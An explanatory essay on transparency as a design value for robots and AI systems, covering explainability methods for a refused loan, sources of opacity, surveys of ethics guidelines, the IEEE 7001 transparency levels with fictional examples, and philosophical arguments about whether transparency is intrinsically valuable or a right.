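# Transparency as one value among several in the design of robots and AI systems

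## What does transparency mean in a machine system, and why do people ask for it?

In the design of robots and artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means that a system or its makers give someone honest, relevant information about the system in a form that person can use. Governments, companies and professional bodies have made it one of the most common demands in AI ethics. The demand covers machines as different as a care robot in a private home, a driverless car after a crash and a program that ranks job applicants. People also want these machines to respect privacy, resist attack and do their job well, and a designer cannot always satisfy all these demands at once.

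### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and the bank refuses her within a minute. It relied on a scoring model, a program that turns facts about an applicant into an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The bank could tell her several different things:

- that a machine made the decision, and whether any member of staff looked at it
- which data about her the bank used, and where it got them
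- how the model works in general, and how often it errs
- why the bank refused her in particular
- what would have had to be different for her to get the loan
- who answers for the decision, and how she can appeal

Each item on the list contributes to transparency. The bank could also give her the program's source code, but that would count as transparency only if she could read it, because the definition requires a form she can use.

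Explainability is the part of transparency that makes a system's decisions understandable to non-experts. In the loan case, it would be a letter explaining in plain words why the bank turned her down. It does not cover where the data came from or how she could appeal. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson et al., 2022) therefore treats the usual approaches to explainability as too narrow a basis for policy.

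The difficulty of writing that letter depends on the model. An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches an output. For example, the bank might use a scorecard. Every applicant starts with 40 points, gains 1 for each €1,000 of yearly income and 5 for each year in the current job, and loses 1 for each €1,000 of debt and 15 for each payment missed in the past year. The bank lends at 60 points or more. The woman earns €30,000, has held her job for two years, owes €12,000 and has missed one payment, so her score is 40 + 30 + 10 − 12 − 15 = 53. The bank refuses her the loan, and anyone with the scorecard and her details can check that decision by hand.

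Many lenders could instead choose a model that combines hundreds of decision trees over hundreds of facts, but that model has no such sum to read. The bank can then offer a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward without simplifying the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published a well-known method of this kind in 2016. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her application and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and lists the facts with the largest weights. She might learn that the missed payment hurt her application most and the debt second. This explanation is approximate and holds only for applications close to hers.

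A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. On the scorecard, "without the missed payment you would have got the loan" is one, since her score would have been 68. "With debts of €5,000 you would have got the loan" is another, and just as true. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in 2017 with data protection law in mind. Its attraction is that the bank only has to run the model on altered facts and doesn't have to reveal its inner workings. It also resembles everyday explanations, which Larsson and Heintz (2020), relaying a finding from social science in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, describe as contrastive (why this and not that), selective and social. But selection means that somebody at the bank decides which of the true counterfactuals she hears.

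### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the lack of transparency, and Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three sources of it. The first is deliberate secrecy. The bank keeps its scorecard's points table to itself, perhaps as a trade secret or to stop applicants from exploiting it. The second is the audience's lack of technical skill. Even if the bank published its code, the woman could not read it. The third is the model's complexity. Even the engineers who built the hundreds of trees, with access to every file, cannot follow how the trees together produced one refusal.

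The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court order can end secrecy, but it won't make a complex model easier to understand. Teaching and plain language help when people lack the skill to understand the system. If the problem is complexity, the bank must either switch to an interpretable model or settle for explanations after the fact. One system can have all of these problems at once, and a bank that blames complexity may also want to keep something secret.

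Larsson and Heintz add causes that lie outside the model. Companies trade personal data through chains so long that the bank may not know where a fact about the applicant came from. Each applicant sees only her own result, so she cannot tell whether the bank refuses people from her district twice as often as others. Even a supervisory authority may struggle to detect this, because its access is limited.

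### From optics to ethics guidelines

"Transparent" originally described something that lets light pass through it. Physics and materials science still use the word this way, and this literal sense accounts for a large share of academic use. When Larsson and Heintz searched a large index of scientific journals, they found almost no publications on "transparency" before 1970. The number climbed steeply from 1990, reaching almost 7,000 in 2018, and more of the publications came from physics than from any other field. The rise is therefore weak evidence of growing political interest in transparency, especially since scientific publishing as a whole grew over the same decades.

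The way people used the word better supports the political story. In the 1990s, campaigning organisations and supranational institutions made transparency a slogan of their work against corruption, reasoning that officials would find it harder to steal if the public could watch them. After the financial crises of the mid-1990s and the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, economists and regulators took it up as a cure for information asymmetry, where one party to a deal knows more than the other. The ideal already had a long history in political philosophy and public law, and *A History of Ideological Transparency* traces one form of the language to the eighteenth century.

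People have worried about automated judgement since the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumer credit by machine, but they began to talk about it in terms of transparency much later. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made transparency one of seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Around the same time, a working group at the IEEE, a professional body, was drafting a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

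By then the word had gained positive associations that owed little to argument. Larsson and Heintz attribute them to the metaphor of knowing as seeing, which is so common that speakers rarely notice it. People "see" a point, "shed light" on a problem and call a system they cannot understand a "black box". Because knowledge is good to have, transparency sounds good too. Their argument comes from the theory of language, and they claim only that the metaphor may affect debates about regulation. As an example of the risk, they cite a study of data brokers, the firms that buy and sell personal information. It concluded that promises of transparency in that industry could deflect regulation and, at worst, create "an illusion of reform".

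In *The anatomy of transparency* (2016), the legal scholar Ida Koivisto calls transparency a "socio-legal ideal". It is an ideal because the word is evaluative as well as descriptive, so saying that a bank lacks transparency criticises it. The ideal is partly legal because it developed around public law and rules such as those that give citizens access to official documents, and partly social because people now apply it far beyond anything the law defines. In *The Digital Rear Window* (2021), Koivisto observes that an institution without a transparency policy looks as if it has something to hide, so institutions copy such policies from one another. She finds a "covert 'pro' attitude" in the concept, meaning that people approve of transparency before anyone has named a benefit.

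On Koivisto's account, the ideal of transparency promises that citizens can see power with their own eyes and so keep it in check. She objects that power has no appearance. Nobody can photograph a government's reasoning, or a bank's, so someone has to represent it in reports, statistics or diagrams, and whoever does so chooses what to include and what to leave out. People who hold the ideal therefore have to rely on representations even though they distrust them. The refusal letter is a small example, because the woman reads a text that the bank composed and does not see the bank's reasoning for herself. Koivisto's argument is conceptual and leaves open how faithful any particular letter is, but it gives a reason to ask who made a disclosure and for what purpose. In a doctoral thesis on the European Union's AI policy, Söderlund examines AI transparency as, among other things, a "floating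 signifier", a term that different speakers can use with different meanings.

### How widely the guidelines agree

The best-known measure of how widely AI ethics guidelines endorse transparency is a worldwide survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They collected 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, and coded the principles in each. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

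The figure of 73 overstates the agreement. Jobin and colleagues counted eight terms as transparency, among them explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, so a company's promise to communicate well and a regulator's demand for an audit could be counted together. The guidelines varied greatly on what to disclose, which included the use of AI, source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, who bears responsibility, and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits as a remedy, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The sample was also weighted heavily towards rich countries, with 34 documents from the United States and the United Kingdom and none from any single African or South American country.

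*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. Transparency again came first, appearing in 82.5% of them, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. It was not among the ten most cited principles in documents from 2014, but by 2018 it dominated. Governments mentioned it most, in 89.5% of their documents, whereas private companies most often mentioned reliability and civil society groups fairness. Of the 200 documents, 98% were non-binding.

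Transparency is well established as one of the handful of principles that most guideline writers endorse, but its lead over the others is less certain because counts differ. Thilo Hagendorff, who picked 21 documents that seemed important in the international debate, found transparency in 68% of them, behind accountability, privacy and justice at 77% each. *Ethics Without Teeth* (2026), a study of 54 national and international declarations from 2017 to 2025, reports 100% for fairness, accountability and privacy and 75% for transparency, though these percentages seem to count world regions rather than documents.

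### What people want it for

In the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read, the usual reason for transparency was to reduce harm and improve AI. Some writers cited legal reasons or trust, and a few cited participation and democracy. In the loan case, these broad aims become more specific, and each requires different information.

Developers and auditors want to find faults, so they need test results for different groups of applicants and access to the data the model learned from. Unfair results tend to arise from the way data and learning interact, and someone who read only the code would very probably miss them. The bank's loan officers need calibrated trust, which means relying on the model as much as its accuracy warrants. A frank statement of where it tends to go wrong helps them decide when to overrule it. Accountability means that someone must answer for the outcome to a regulator,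 a court or the public, so an investigator will ask for records of who chose the model and what they knew about it.

The applicant may want to contest the decision, but she cannot reply that she never missed a payment until she learns that a missed payment counted against her. The preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", although legal scholars disagree about when, if ever, a person can invoke it. She also needs information before the decision is made, because she cannot properly consent to the bank reading her account transactions unless she knows that it will use them to calculate a score. Evidence is needed to determine whether disclosure achieves any of these purposes.

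Two values conflict in a design when the designers have no option that gives more of one without giving less of the other. Many apparent conflicts are only the result of bad design. If the bank posts a detailed account of the woman's debts to an address she shares with four flatmates, it harms her privacy for the sake of transparency, but it could have put the same letter behind a login and been just as transparent. A real trade-off begins once the designers have used up such improvements. If the bank tries to justify its refusal by showing her similar customers who did get loans, each added detail makes the comparison easier for her to check but exposes more of those customers' finances.

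The European expert group acknowledged the problem in its first draft, in 2018, writing that "transparency can open the door to misuse". Suppose the bank using the scorecard tells refused applicants, "with debts of €5,000 you would have got the loan". This gives an honest applicant a goal to save towards. Another applicant will borrow €7,000 from a cousin, pay down the card for a week and apply again. That applicant will score exactly 60 but be no more likely to repay the loan.

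## Why is transparency not one fixed property?

How transparent a robot is depends on who is trying to understand it, whereas its energy use is the same whoever measures it. A data log that helps an accident investigator may mean nothing to the robot's owner. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, write that transparency is "not a singular property of systems". In their example, an ordinary user does not need to understand a robot as well as the engineer who repairs it, but may need explanations of behaviour that the engineer finds obvious.

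They add that transparency is like any other ethical or socio-legal value in this respect. They don't explain the comparison, but privacy illustrates it. A patient expects her nurse, but not her neighbours, to know her diagnosis, so whether a hospital respects her privacy depends on who learns what, and why.

### What to show, how much of it and in what form

An earlier source for this idea in robotics, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017), reviewed the field and found researchers using the word in several senses. In the Principles of Robotics from the EPSRC, a British research council, it meant only that a robot should not deceive vulnerable people about being a machine. Other researchers meant reports of how often a system errs, or alerts when it behaves unexpectedly. Theodorou and colleagues wanted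 a more general sense, in which a user should be able to ask the robot at any time about its abilities, goals, progress, sensor readings, reliability and any unexpected events.

A robot that reported all of this to everyone all the time would be unusable. Its control program may call elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, far faster than a person can follow. The designer therefore has to decide which information is relevant to each kind of user, at what level of abstraction to give it, and how to present it.

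On relevance, Theodorou and colleagues cite a field study in which people without technical training neither understood nor remembered information from technical inputs such as sensors, although they could grasp basic ideas of machine learning. A robot's developer, however, needs sensor readings to calibrate it. Abstraction matters most when there is a lot to report. For a swarm of small robots, a designer could show averages for the whole swarm and let a specialist open up the data on each robot. A progress bar could likewise replace a list of the actions a robot is taking towards its goal. As for presentation, a program can call on elements of the robot's plan thousands of times a minute. Spoken reports cannot keep up with that, but a diagram of the plan can if each element blinks when the program calls on it.

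The right choice also depends on the machine and its purpose. Theodorou and colleagues expect the professional operator of a military robot to need far more detail than a visitor talking to a robot receptionist. They offer much of this as a hypothesis and knew of no study that compared visual with spoken presentation. They also warn that transparency can make some robots less useful. They did establish that an instruction to make a robot transparent is incomplete unless it specifies the user.

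### How the IEEE standard works

Theodorou and Wortham later joined Winfield in describing P7001, a draft IEEE standard. Because definitions of transparency differ, the drafters settled for a workable one of their own. It requires the information that a system or its designers give a stakeholder to be honest, to be relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and to be presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". This definition includes all three choices from 2017. It is slightly narrower than the rest of the standard, which also covers notices telling bystanders what a robot records, even though such notices don't explain anything the robot did.

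The drafters sorted the people who need information into five stakeholder groups:

- Users want to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict it and rely on it to the right degree.
- The general public, including bystanders, needs to recognise a machine as a machine and to know what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence that the makers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. At higher levels this can include source code and the origin of the training data.
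- Accident investigators need a record of events like the one they get from an aircraft's flight recorder.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on what the other groups receive, and also on how the maker runs its business, for example whether it has certified quality management.

Designers, manufacturers and operators are missing from the list because they are the ones who apply the standard.

Each group has its own scale from 0, which means no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. Each level above 0 is a written requirement, and the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably meets it. The drafters chose five levels as a compromise between having a fine scale and keeping neighbouring levels distinguishable. They set level 1 at what a well-designed system already offers or could easily offer. Higher levels go beyond common practice, and some required techniques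 that were still being researched in 2021. Winfield and colleagues give two of the scales, in shortened form and for robots only, as follows.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
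| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For most groups, including investigators, the levels are cumulative. A robot that logs the reasons for its decisions also logs the decisions themselves and the sensor inputs. The users' levels are an exception, because a maker may supply the simulation (level 2) instead of the manual (level 1). An assessor therefore lists every user level that the robot meets.

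A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. Winfield and colleagues say that practically every present-day robot would comply because it comes with a manual, even if it records nothing that accident investigators could use. They accept that this minimum might be enough for some harmless uses, but they say that describing a system only as "compliant" is misleading. The proper description gives the level for each group separately, and a high level for one group creates no expectation about the others. Each level should depend on how much harm the system could do, which designers determine by ethical risk assessment.

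There are two ways to use the scales. A System Transparency Assessment records what an existing system offers each group. In a System Transparency Specification, the designers of a future system decide what it must offer each group and write down their reasons. Unlike an assessment, which reports facts about a product, a specification is a decision that people can disagree with like any other.

### A toy bear and a hospital cleaner

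Winfield and colleagues illustrate transparency assessment with RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear. It has a wireless internet connection, a chatbot, cameras for eyes that let it recognise faces, and motorised limbs for shuffling and crawling. An earlier ethical risk assessment identified dangers ranging from overheating batteries to a child's belief that the bear cares for her. It also found that the bear kept no log of events, which made it almost impossible to investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added a recorder.

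For users, RoboTED reaches level 1 through a manual for parents, which explains the risks of addiction, deception and misplaced trust, and shows how to guard against hackers and check that personal data has been deleted. An online visual guide for parents and children raises this to level 2. For the general public, the bear reaches level 1 because it announces that it is a robot whenever it powers up or wakes. For certifiers, it reaches level 2 because they can consult a description of the system and of how its makers validated it, and because it has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys. It also reaches level 2 for investigators, because of its new data log, and for lawyers, because they can read the ethical risk assessment.

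These results are clear, but they also show how coarse the groups are. Parent and child both count as users, although the parent reads the manual and the child may come to think that the bear loves her.

The other example is a specification written by nextVac, an imaginary company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to build one for hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its designers visit such places and talk to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then write a transparency specification, followed by a first product specification, which they put through an ethical risk assessment. They repeat the process until the product is technically feasible and meets its ethical and transparency needs.

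| Stakeholder group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac's cleaner, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

For four of the five groups, the designers ask for more transparency than RoboTED offers. Bystanders will be able to see where the cleaner's sensors are and find out what data it stores, which will include no personal data. Certifiers will get a simulation of the robot. Lawyers will be able to follow complete audit trails for quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance.

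The designers also leave some features out on purpose. Users will get a manual and an interactive guide, but no function for asking the cleaner why it did something or what it would do. The machine will have only a few behaviours, signalled by lights and sounds, so it doesn't need a complex interface. Investigators will get a log of high-level decisions, but not the reasons behind them or special tools for viewing the log. The designers argue that these are unnecessary for a machine that has few behaviours and does not learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in making designers justify the levels they reject as well as those they choose.

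The specification's Level 3 for investigators looks optimistic, because it requires a log that follows an open or industry standard, and Winfield and colleagues themselves report that no such standard yet existed for robots in general. Both products are also fictional, invented by people who helped draft the standard. The examples show how the method works, but not whether two independent assessors would agree about a real product, or whether a company under commercial pressure would be as conscientious as nextVac.

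### The published standard and its reception

IEEE (2022) published the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on 4 March 2022. It applies to physical systems such as driverless vehicles and care robots, and to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. Its general principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. According to the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue of AI standards, the standard covers the engineering process and how a system's parts interact, but not the transparency of one system to another.

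The 2021 paper left the top level for users undefined. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) gives its later wording as "a continuous explanation of the behaviour, which adapts to the user's needs and context". Schor and colleagues worked from the August 2021 draft and found no changes in the published text that mattered for their purposes. The drafters had separated five groups because people need different things, and the new level allows for the same variation within one group.

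Schor and colleagues used an online questionnaire and then interviews to find out what designers thought of the standard's definitions and recommendations. The designers thought transparency was important and difficult to implement, and they welcomed support, but many did not find the recommendations particularly appropriate. The researchers collected their data between September and December 2021, before the standard was published, so the study is evidence of how designers received the standard, not of how they use it.

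Evidence that the IEEE standard is used is harder to find. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents it as a tool for designers and operators during development, alongside a certification programme called CertifAIEd, but doesn't give the number of products assessed. A catalogue entry lists the 2021 edition as active and the most recent, with no amendments or corrections.

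Other standard-setters have adopted the same basic idea. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), from the European standards bodies, is a taxonomy of the information one can give about an AI system. It describes what each item means and how it relates to different stakeholders' aims. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), however, examines the rules on marking AI output in the European Union's AI Act and finds no guidance on adapting transparency to users with different levels of expertise.

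### Other ways to divide the concept

Even writers who divide transparency by audience disagree about who the audiences are. In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) reproduce a list by the researcher Adrian Weller that includes developers, who want to find errors in their system, and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. Neither group is a beneficiary under the IEEE standard. Weller's deployers want users to feel comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system, an aim the users may have no reason to share. Felzmann and colleagues object that the list ignores differences within each group, such as those between disabled and other users. The list also omits visitors whose conversations a smart speaker happens to pick up.

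Larsson et al. divide transparency differently, into four facets that each limit what any audience can learn: explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-off. Explanation concerns what anyone can find out about how a system works. Mediation concerns the words, images and symbols that convey this information. These are never neutral, since a metaphor that highlights one feature plays down another and may not work in translation. Literacy is the audience's ability to use the information it receives. Larsson et al. value literacy but warn that a policy of teaching people about AI can shift responsibility for scrutiny from companies and authorities to individual users. The legal trade-off arises because the law has to balance the public's interest in oversight against interests in secrecy that it also protects, such as a company's competitive advantage.

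The levels on the IEEE scales rise by one each time, but the steps improve different facets of transparency. Turning a manual into a simulation may give the user exactly the same information through a different medium, while a function that answers "why did you just do that?" provides a new explanation. Schor and colleagues describe level 2 for users as "interactive training material", which is a matter of literacy. On the investigators' scale, most steps add new information to the log, but the last one only makes the log easier to read.

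Larsson et al. also suggest that transparency is better understood as a process of negotiation than as a fixed state. Makers, users and authorities have conflicting interests in what is disclosed, and the systems change. A new chatbot in RoboTED could make both last year's manual and the assessment wrong.

Felzmann and colleagues depart furthest from treating transparency as a property. They identify two kinds of transparency in the GDPR. Prospective transparency means telling people in advance how a system will use their data and how it reaches decisions in general, and retrospective transparency means explaining a particular decision afterwards. Both consist of giving people information, which they argue leaves out the relation between provider and user. In their relational account, a disclosure is an act of communication between the two. Its value to the user depends partly on whether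 the provider seems trustworthy, and openness can also signal that the provider is willing to answer for what it does.

Felzmann and colleagues give Google's privacy policy as an example. They found it detailed, and in places very user-friendly, about the types of information Google collects, but its description of the purposes was so vague as to be practically meaningless. Someone who judged the policy only by the number of facts in it would rate it highly. Felzmann and colleagues suspect that the selective detail helps to hide how widely the data might be used.

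Suppose two companies sell identical bears with identical, honest manuals, but one company leaked children's voice recordings last year and denied it. An IEEE assessor would give both bears the same levels for users. On the relational account, parents have good reason to read the two manuals differently. The standard does give some weight to a maker's conduct, since quality management and ethical governance count towards the levels for lawyers, but that evidence isn't meant for parents. The relational account identifies a real difference between the two disclosures, but it is harder to apply. An assessor can check whether a bear has a data log, but has no comparable way to check whether a disclosure is a sincere sign of accountability.

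### Does a scale make transparency measurable after all?

If an assessor can establish that RoboTED reaches level 2 for accident investigators, transparency again looks like a measurable property. Winfield and colleagues describe it as "measurable, testable" in the same paper in which they deny that it is a single property. Högberg (2024), in *Stabilizing Translucencies*, sees a tension in standardizing transparency, because standards are meant to provide stability while people think of transparency as flexible.

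The two statements are compatible because the assessor measures several things and never adds them up. RoboTED's result is a profile of five separate entries, and the standard does not define a total. A sum would mislead. For example, a care robot that answers "what if" questions might reach level 4 for users, 2 for the public, 2 for certifiers, 0 for investigators and 1 for lawyers. These levels add up to 9, as do RoboTED's highest levels. Yet if someone trips over the robot and breaks a hip, investigators can reconstruct the accident from RoboTED's log but have no such evidence from the care robot. Its ability to answer users' questions does not make up for that. The levels are also only ranks, so level 4 cannot be said to be twice as transparent as level 2.

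The objection is partly right, because profiles allow some overall comparisons. The cleaner that nextVac specified matches or beats RoboTED in every group, so it is at least as transparent overall, however a person weights the groups. But when one machine is more transparent to users and another to investigators, the overall ranking depends on whose needs are given more weight.

Even within a single group, the transparency needed depends on its purpose. The drafters report that they sometimes found it hard to foresee what the people in a group would want transparency for, and so struggled to decide what to require. They debated, for instance, whether a plain log is enough or people also need an explanation of it. An explanation is easier to use, but it is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias.

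Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed a questionnaire that combines the parts of transparency into a single score. They wrote 64 statements for people to agree or disagree with on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed 322 people pictures of a robot heading for its charging station, in versions that varied how explainable, legible and predictable its behaviour was. Statistical analysis of the answers left 26 statements in three clusters: illegibility ("The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"), explainability and predictability. In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either transparently or not, and answered in English, German or Italian.

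Angelopoulos and colleagues report the average of all 26 answers as well as the three separate scores. In the picture experiment, changing any one aspect of the robot's behaviour shifted all three scores, which is the best evidence that observers form something like an overall impression. In the video experiment, the average was about two standard deviations higher for the transparent robot, a very large difference. However, the separate scores differed by 1.1 standard deviations for illegibility, 1.6 for predictability and 2.9 for explainability, so the average alone doesn't show that the robot's explanations made by far the biggest difference. The scores are also not fully comparable across the three languages, so a 5 from a German speaker may not mean the same as a 5 from an Italian speaker.

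The larger limitation is that the questionnaire measures transparency as an onlooker perceives it. A fluent but false explanation might well raise the score, though it would not meet the IEEE definition, which requires honesty. The questionnaire also does not cover the needs of certifiers, investigators or lawyers. It works well for comparing how clear two robots seem to the people watching them, and it combines different aspects of that one audience's experience.

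An IEEE committee is drafting the IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*, which will grade systems on principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, with indicators for each. The group approved a first draft in April 2026, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* news page. The association's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a project approved in November 2025, will distinguish partially from fully explainable systems.

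A committee can turn a profile into one usable grade if it agrees on weights, but the grade will depend on the committee's priorities as well as the facts about the system. A hospital choosing between cleaning robots might give heavy weight to bystanders and accident investigators because patients walk the corridors at night. An insurer with the same facts but different priorities could rank the robots in the opposite order.

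## Is transparency good in itself or only for what it achieves?

How much weight transparency deserves against privacy or security depends partly on whether it has intrinsic value (is good for its own sake) or only instrumental value (is good because of what it brings about). Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan without giving reasons, but an independent reviewer rechecks every refusal and corrects every mistake. If transparency matters only because it helps make decisions correct, she has lost nothing, since the reviewer already ensures that. But if she was entitled to the bank's reasons, the bank wronged her even though its decision was right.

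People can be owed something that has no value in itself. Money is good only for what it buys, but an employer who withholds a month's wages and delivers groceries of equal value instead still wrongs the worker. Someone can therefore think transparency is valuable only for its effects and still think banks, courts and employers owe it to people.

### A condition for other values

Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, argue that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself. They call it "pro-ethical", meaning it can help or hinder ethical principles. One of their reasons is that disclosure is often morally neutral. For example, when an operating system tells a user that new e-mail has arrived, it reveals something about its workings, but the disclosure has no ethical importance.

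Turilli and Floridi argue that disclosure becomes ethically important through its relation to other principles. Some of these, such as accountability, safety and informed consent, depend on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001 because they were prone to burst, drivers' safety depended on hearing about it. Other principles, such as privacy and copyright, restrict who may see or use information. Transparency can serve these too, for instance when a consent form tells a patient who will have access to her data. But it can also damage them. Easier access to medical records may help life-saving research but also expose patients to fraud. Turilli and Floridi conclude that neither full disclosure nor full secrecy is a safe policy, and that organisations have to judge case by case.

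Paul Hayes disputes the label "pro-ethical" in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations* (2020). He points out that people can use their liberty to commit terrible crimes, yet nobody concludes that liberty is not a value. This comparison answers the argument from harm well. Requiring transparency to be honest also excludes some of the harmful cases, such as the false accounts of the energy company Enron, which are among Turilli and Floridi's examples. The medical records remain a problem, but as an ordinary conflict between two values. Hayes agrees, however, that transparency is valuable only for what it leads to.

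### Can an explanation be valuable for its own sake?

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations promote fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves because systems that nobody can explain can dehumanise people. The paper offers separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualisation. *Alienation and the AI-Driven Workplace* makes a similar claim about explanations of how one's workplace and economic institutions function, arguing that people need to understand their social world before they can take up a fitting attitude towards it. A teacher in an oppressive society, for example, has to work out what it means to be a good teacher there.

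One objection is that these explanations still seem to be good for something else, such as dignity or a fitting attitude. A defender can reply by distinguishing a means from a part. A taxi is a means of getting to a concert, and a bus would do as well, but hearing the music is part of attending the concert, and nothing can replace it. If giving someone reasons is part of treating them as a reasoning person, a substitute that produces the same decisions without reasons would still leave out part of that treatment.

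Even if the bank refused the woman correctly and she has no wish to appeal or apply again, many people would think that "the computer says no" was a poor way to treat her. That intuition gives the view some support, though people may have it only because reasons are useful in most other cases. The argument also covers only part of transparency, since an unreadable data log may frustrate an accident investigator but doesn't dehumanise anyone. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) connects the demand for explanations with procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its result.

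### A duty that others can outweigh

Hayes argues for a moral duty of transparency without treating transparency as good in itself. Hayes defines transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant information about something exists and people can find, obtain and understand it. In this view, transparency is good because it leads to knowledge, which is good in itself.

Hayes's duty to make things "knowable" builds on Kant's rule that one should treat people as ends and never merely as means, which earlier writers had used to defend honesty and openness. Following the philosophers W. D. Ross and Robert Audi, Hayes derives this more specific duty from a list of basic duties. Hayes argues that sharing knowledge benefits people, that depriving them of it would be unjust, and that the duty not to lie requires the shared information to be true. Those who take on certain kinds of power also implicitly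 promise to be open about how they use it.

Transparency is then a pro tanto duty, one that always counts but can be outweighed by a stronger duty. Hayes calls it "overridable but ineradicable". Suppose someone asks the police what makes their number-plate cameras fail. The police may refuse, because the answer would help fleeing criminals and the refusal probably does the questioner no harm. A defendant who asks which facts went into a score predicting whether he will reoffend has a much stronger claim, because without them he may be unable to challenge the score and could receive an unfair prison sentence. Hayes concludes that nobody should use a system that cannot be explained with reasonable effort for decisions that carry a significant risk of harm.

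Honesty alone cannot support this duty, because a bank that gives no reasons has not lied. The argument also needs the premises about justice and implicit promises, which are most convincing where one party has power over another. For example, a court owes a defendant much more transparency than a shopkeeper owes passers-by about an unusual stock-control program.

Hayes's later work gives more attention to purpose. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency by its object, its audience and what the audience needs the information for. "Moral transparency" means that people have enough information to explain how a system supports or conflicts with relevant values. A bank would meet this standard only if its audience could judge, for example, whether the training data made the model unfair. Hayes and colleagues again describe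 transparency's value as instrumental.

### A right to explanation

A general duty of openness leaves unclear who may demand what. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) addresses this with a moral argument that does not depend on whether the law already grants a right to explanation. The paper's example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to dismiss, but the model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

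Vredenburgh grounds the right in an interest called informed self-advocacy. People want to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their conduct to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. The interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as the criminal justice system or, in many societies, the credit market. Such an interest supports a right only if the interest is under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the resulting burdens are tolerable.

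The right covers the information people need to advocate for themselves. To contest a rule or its application, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards. The lender in the loan case would explain why it counts missed payments and what tends to help borrowers repay. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, this would give little help to the applicant who borrows from a cousin for a week, because it concerns what actually makes people able to repay.

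Evidence of unfairness may not be enough without the reasons for a decision. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants without such a father would not have known what to make of a red score and would have needed the employers' reasons for thinking the test relevant.

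To keep the burden tolerable, Vredenburgh asks decision-makers only for a high-level description of their rules, not a personal account of every decision. Free experts, like the caseworkers who help people with welfare claims, would help people use that description. This arrangement makes the right more practical but weakens the argument that explanations are indispensable. A free advocate who saw hundreds of cases like Behm's might detect discrimination from the pattern of rejections before any employer explained anything. Vredenburgh accepts a version of this point, since in hiring the demand for an explanation may come only after evidence of unfairness has emerged.

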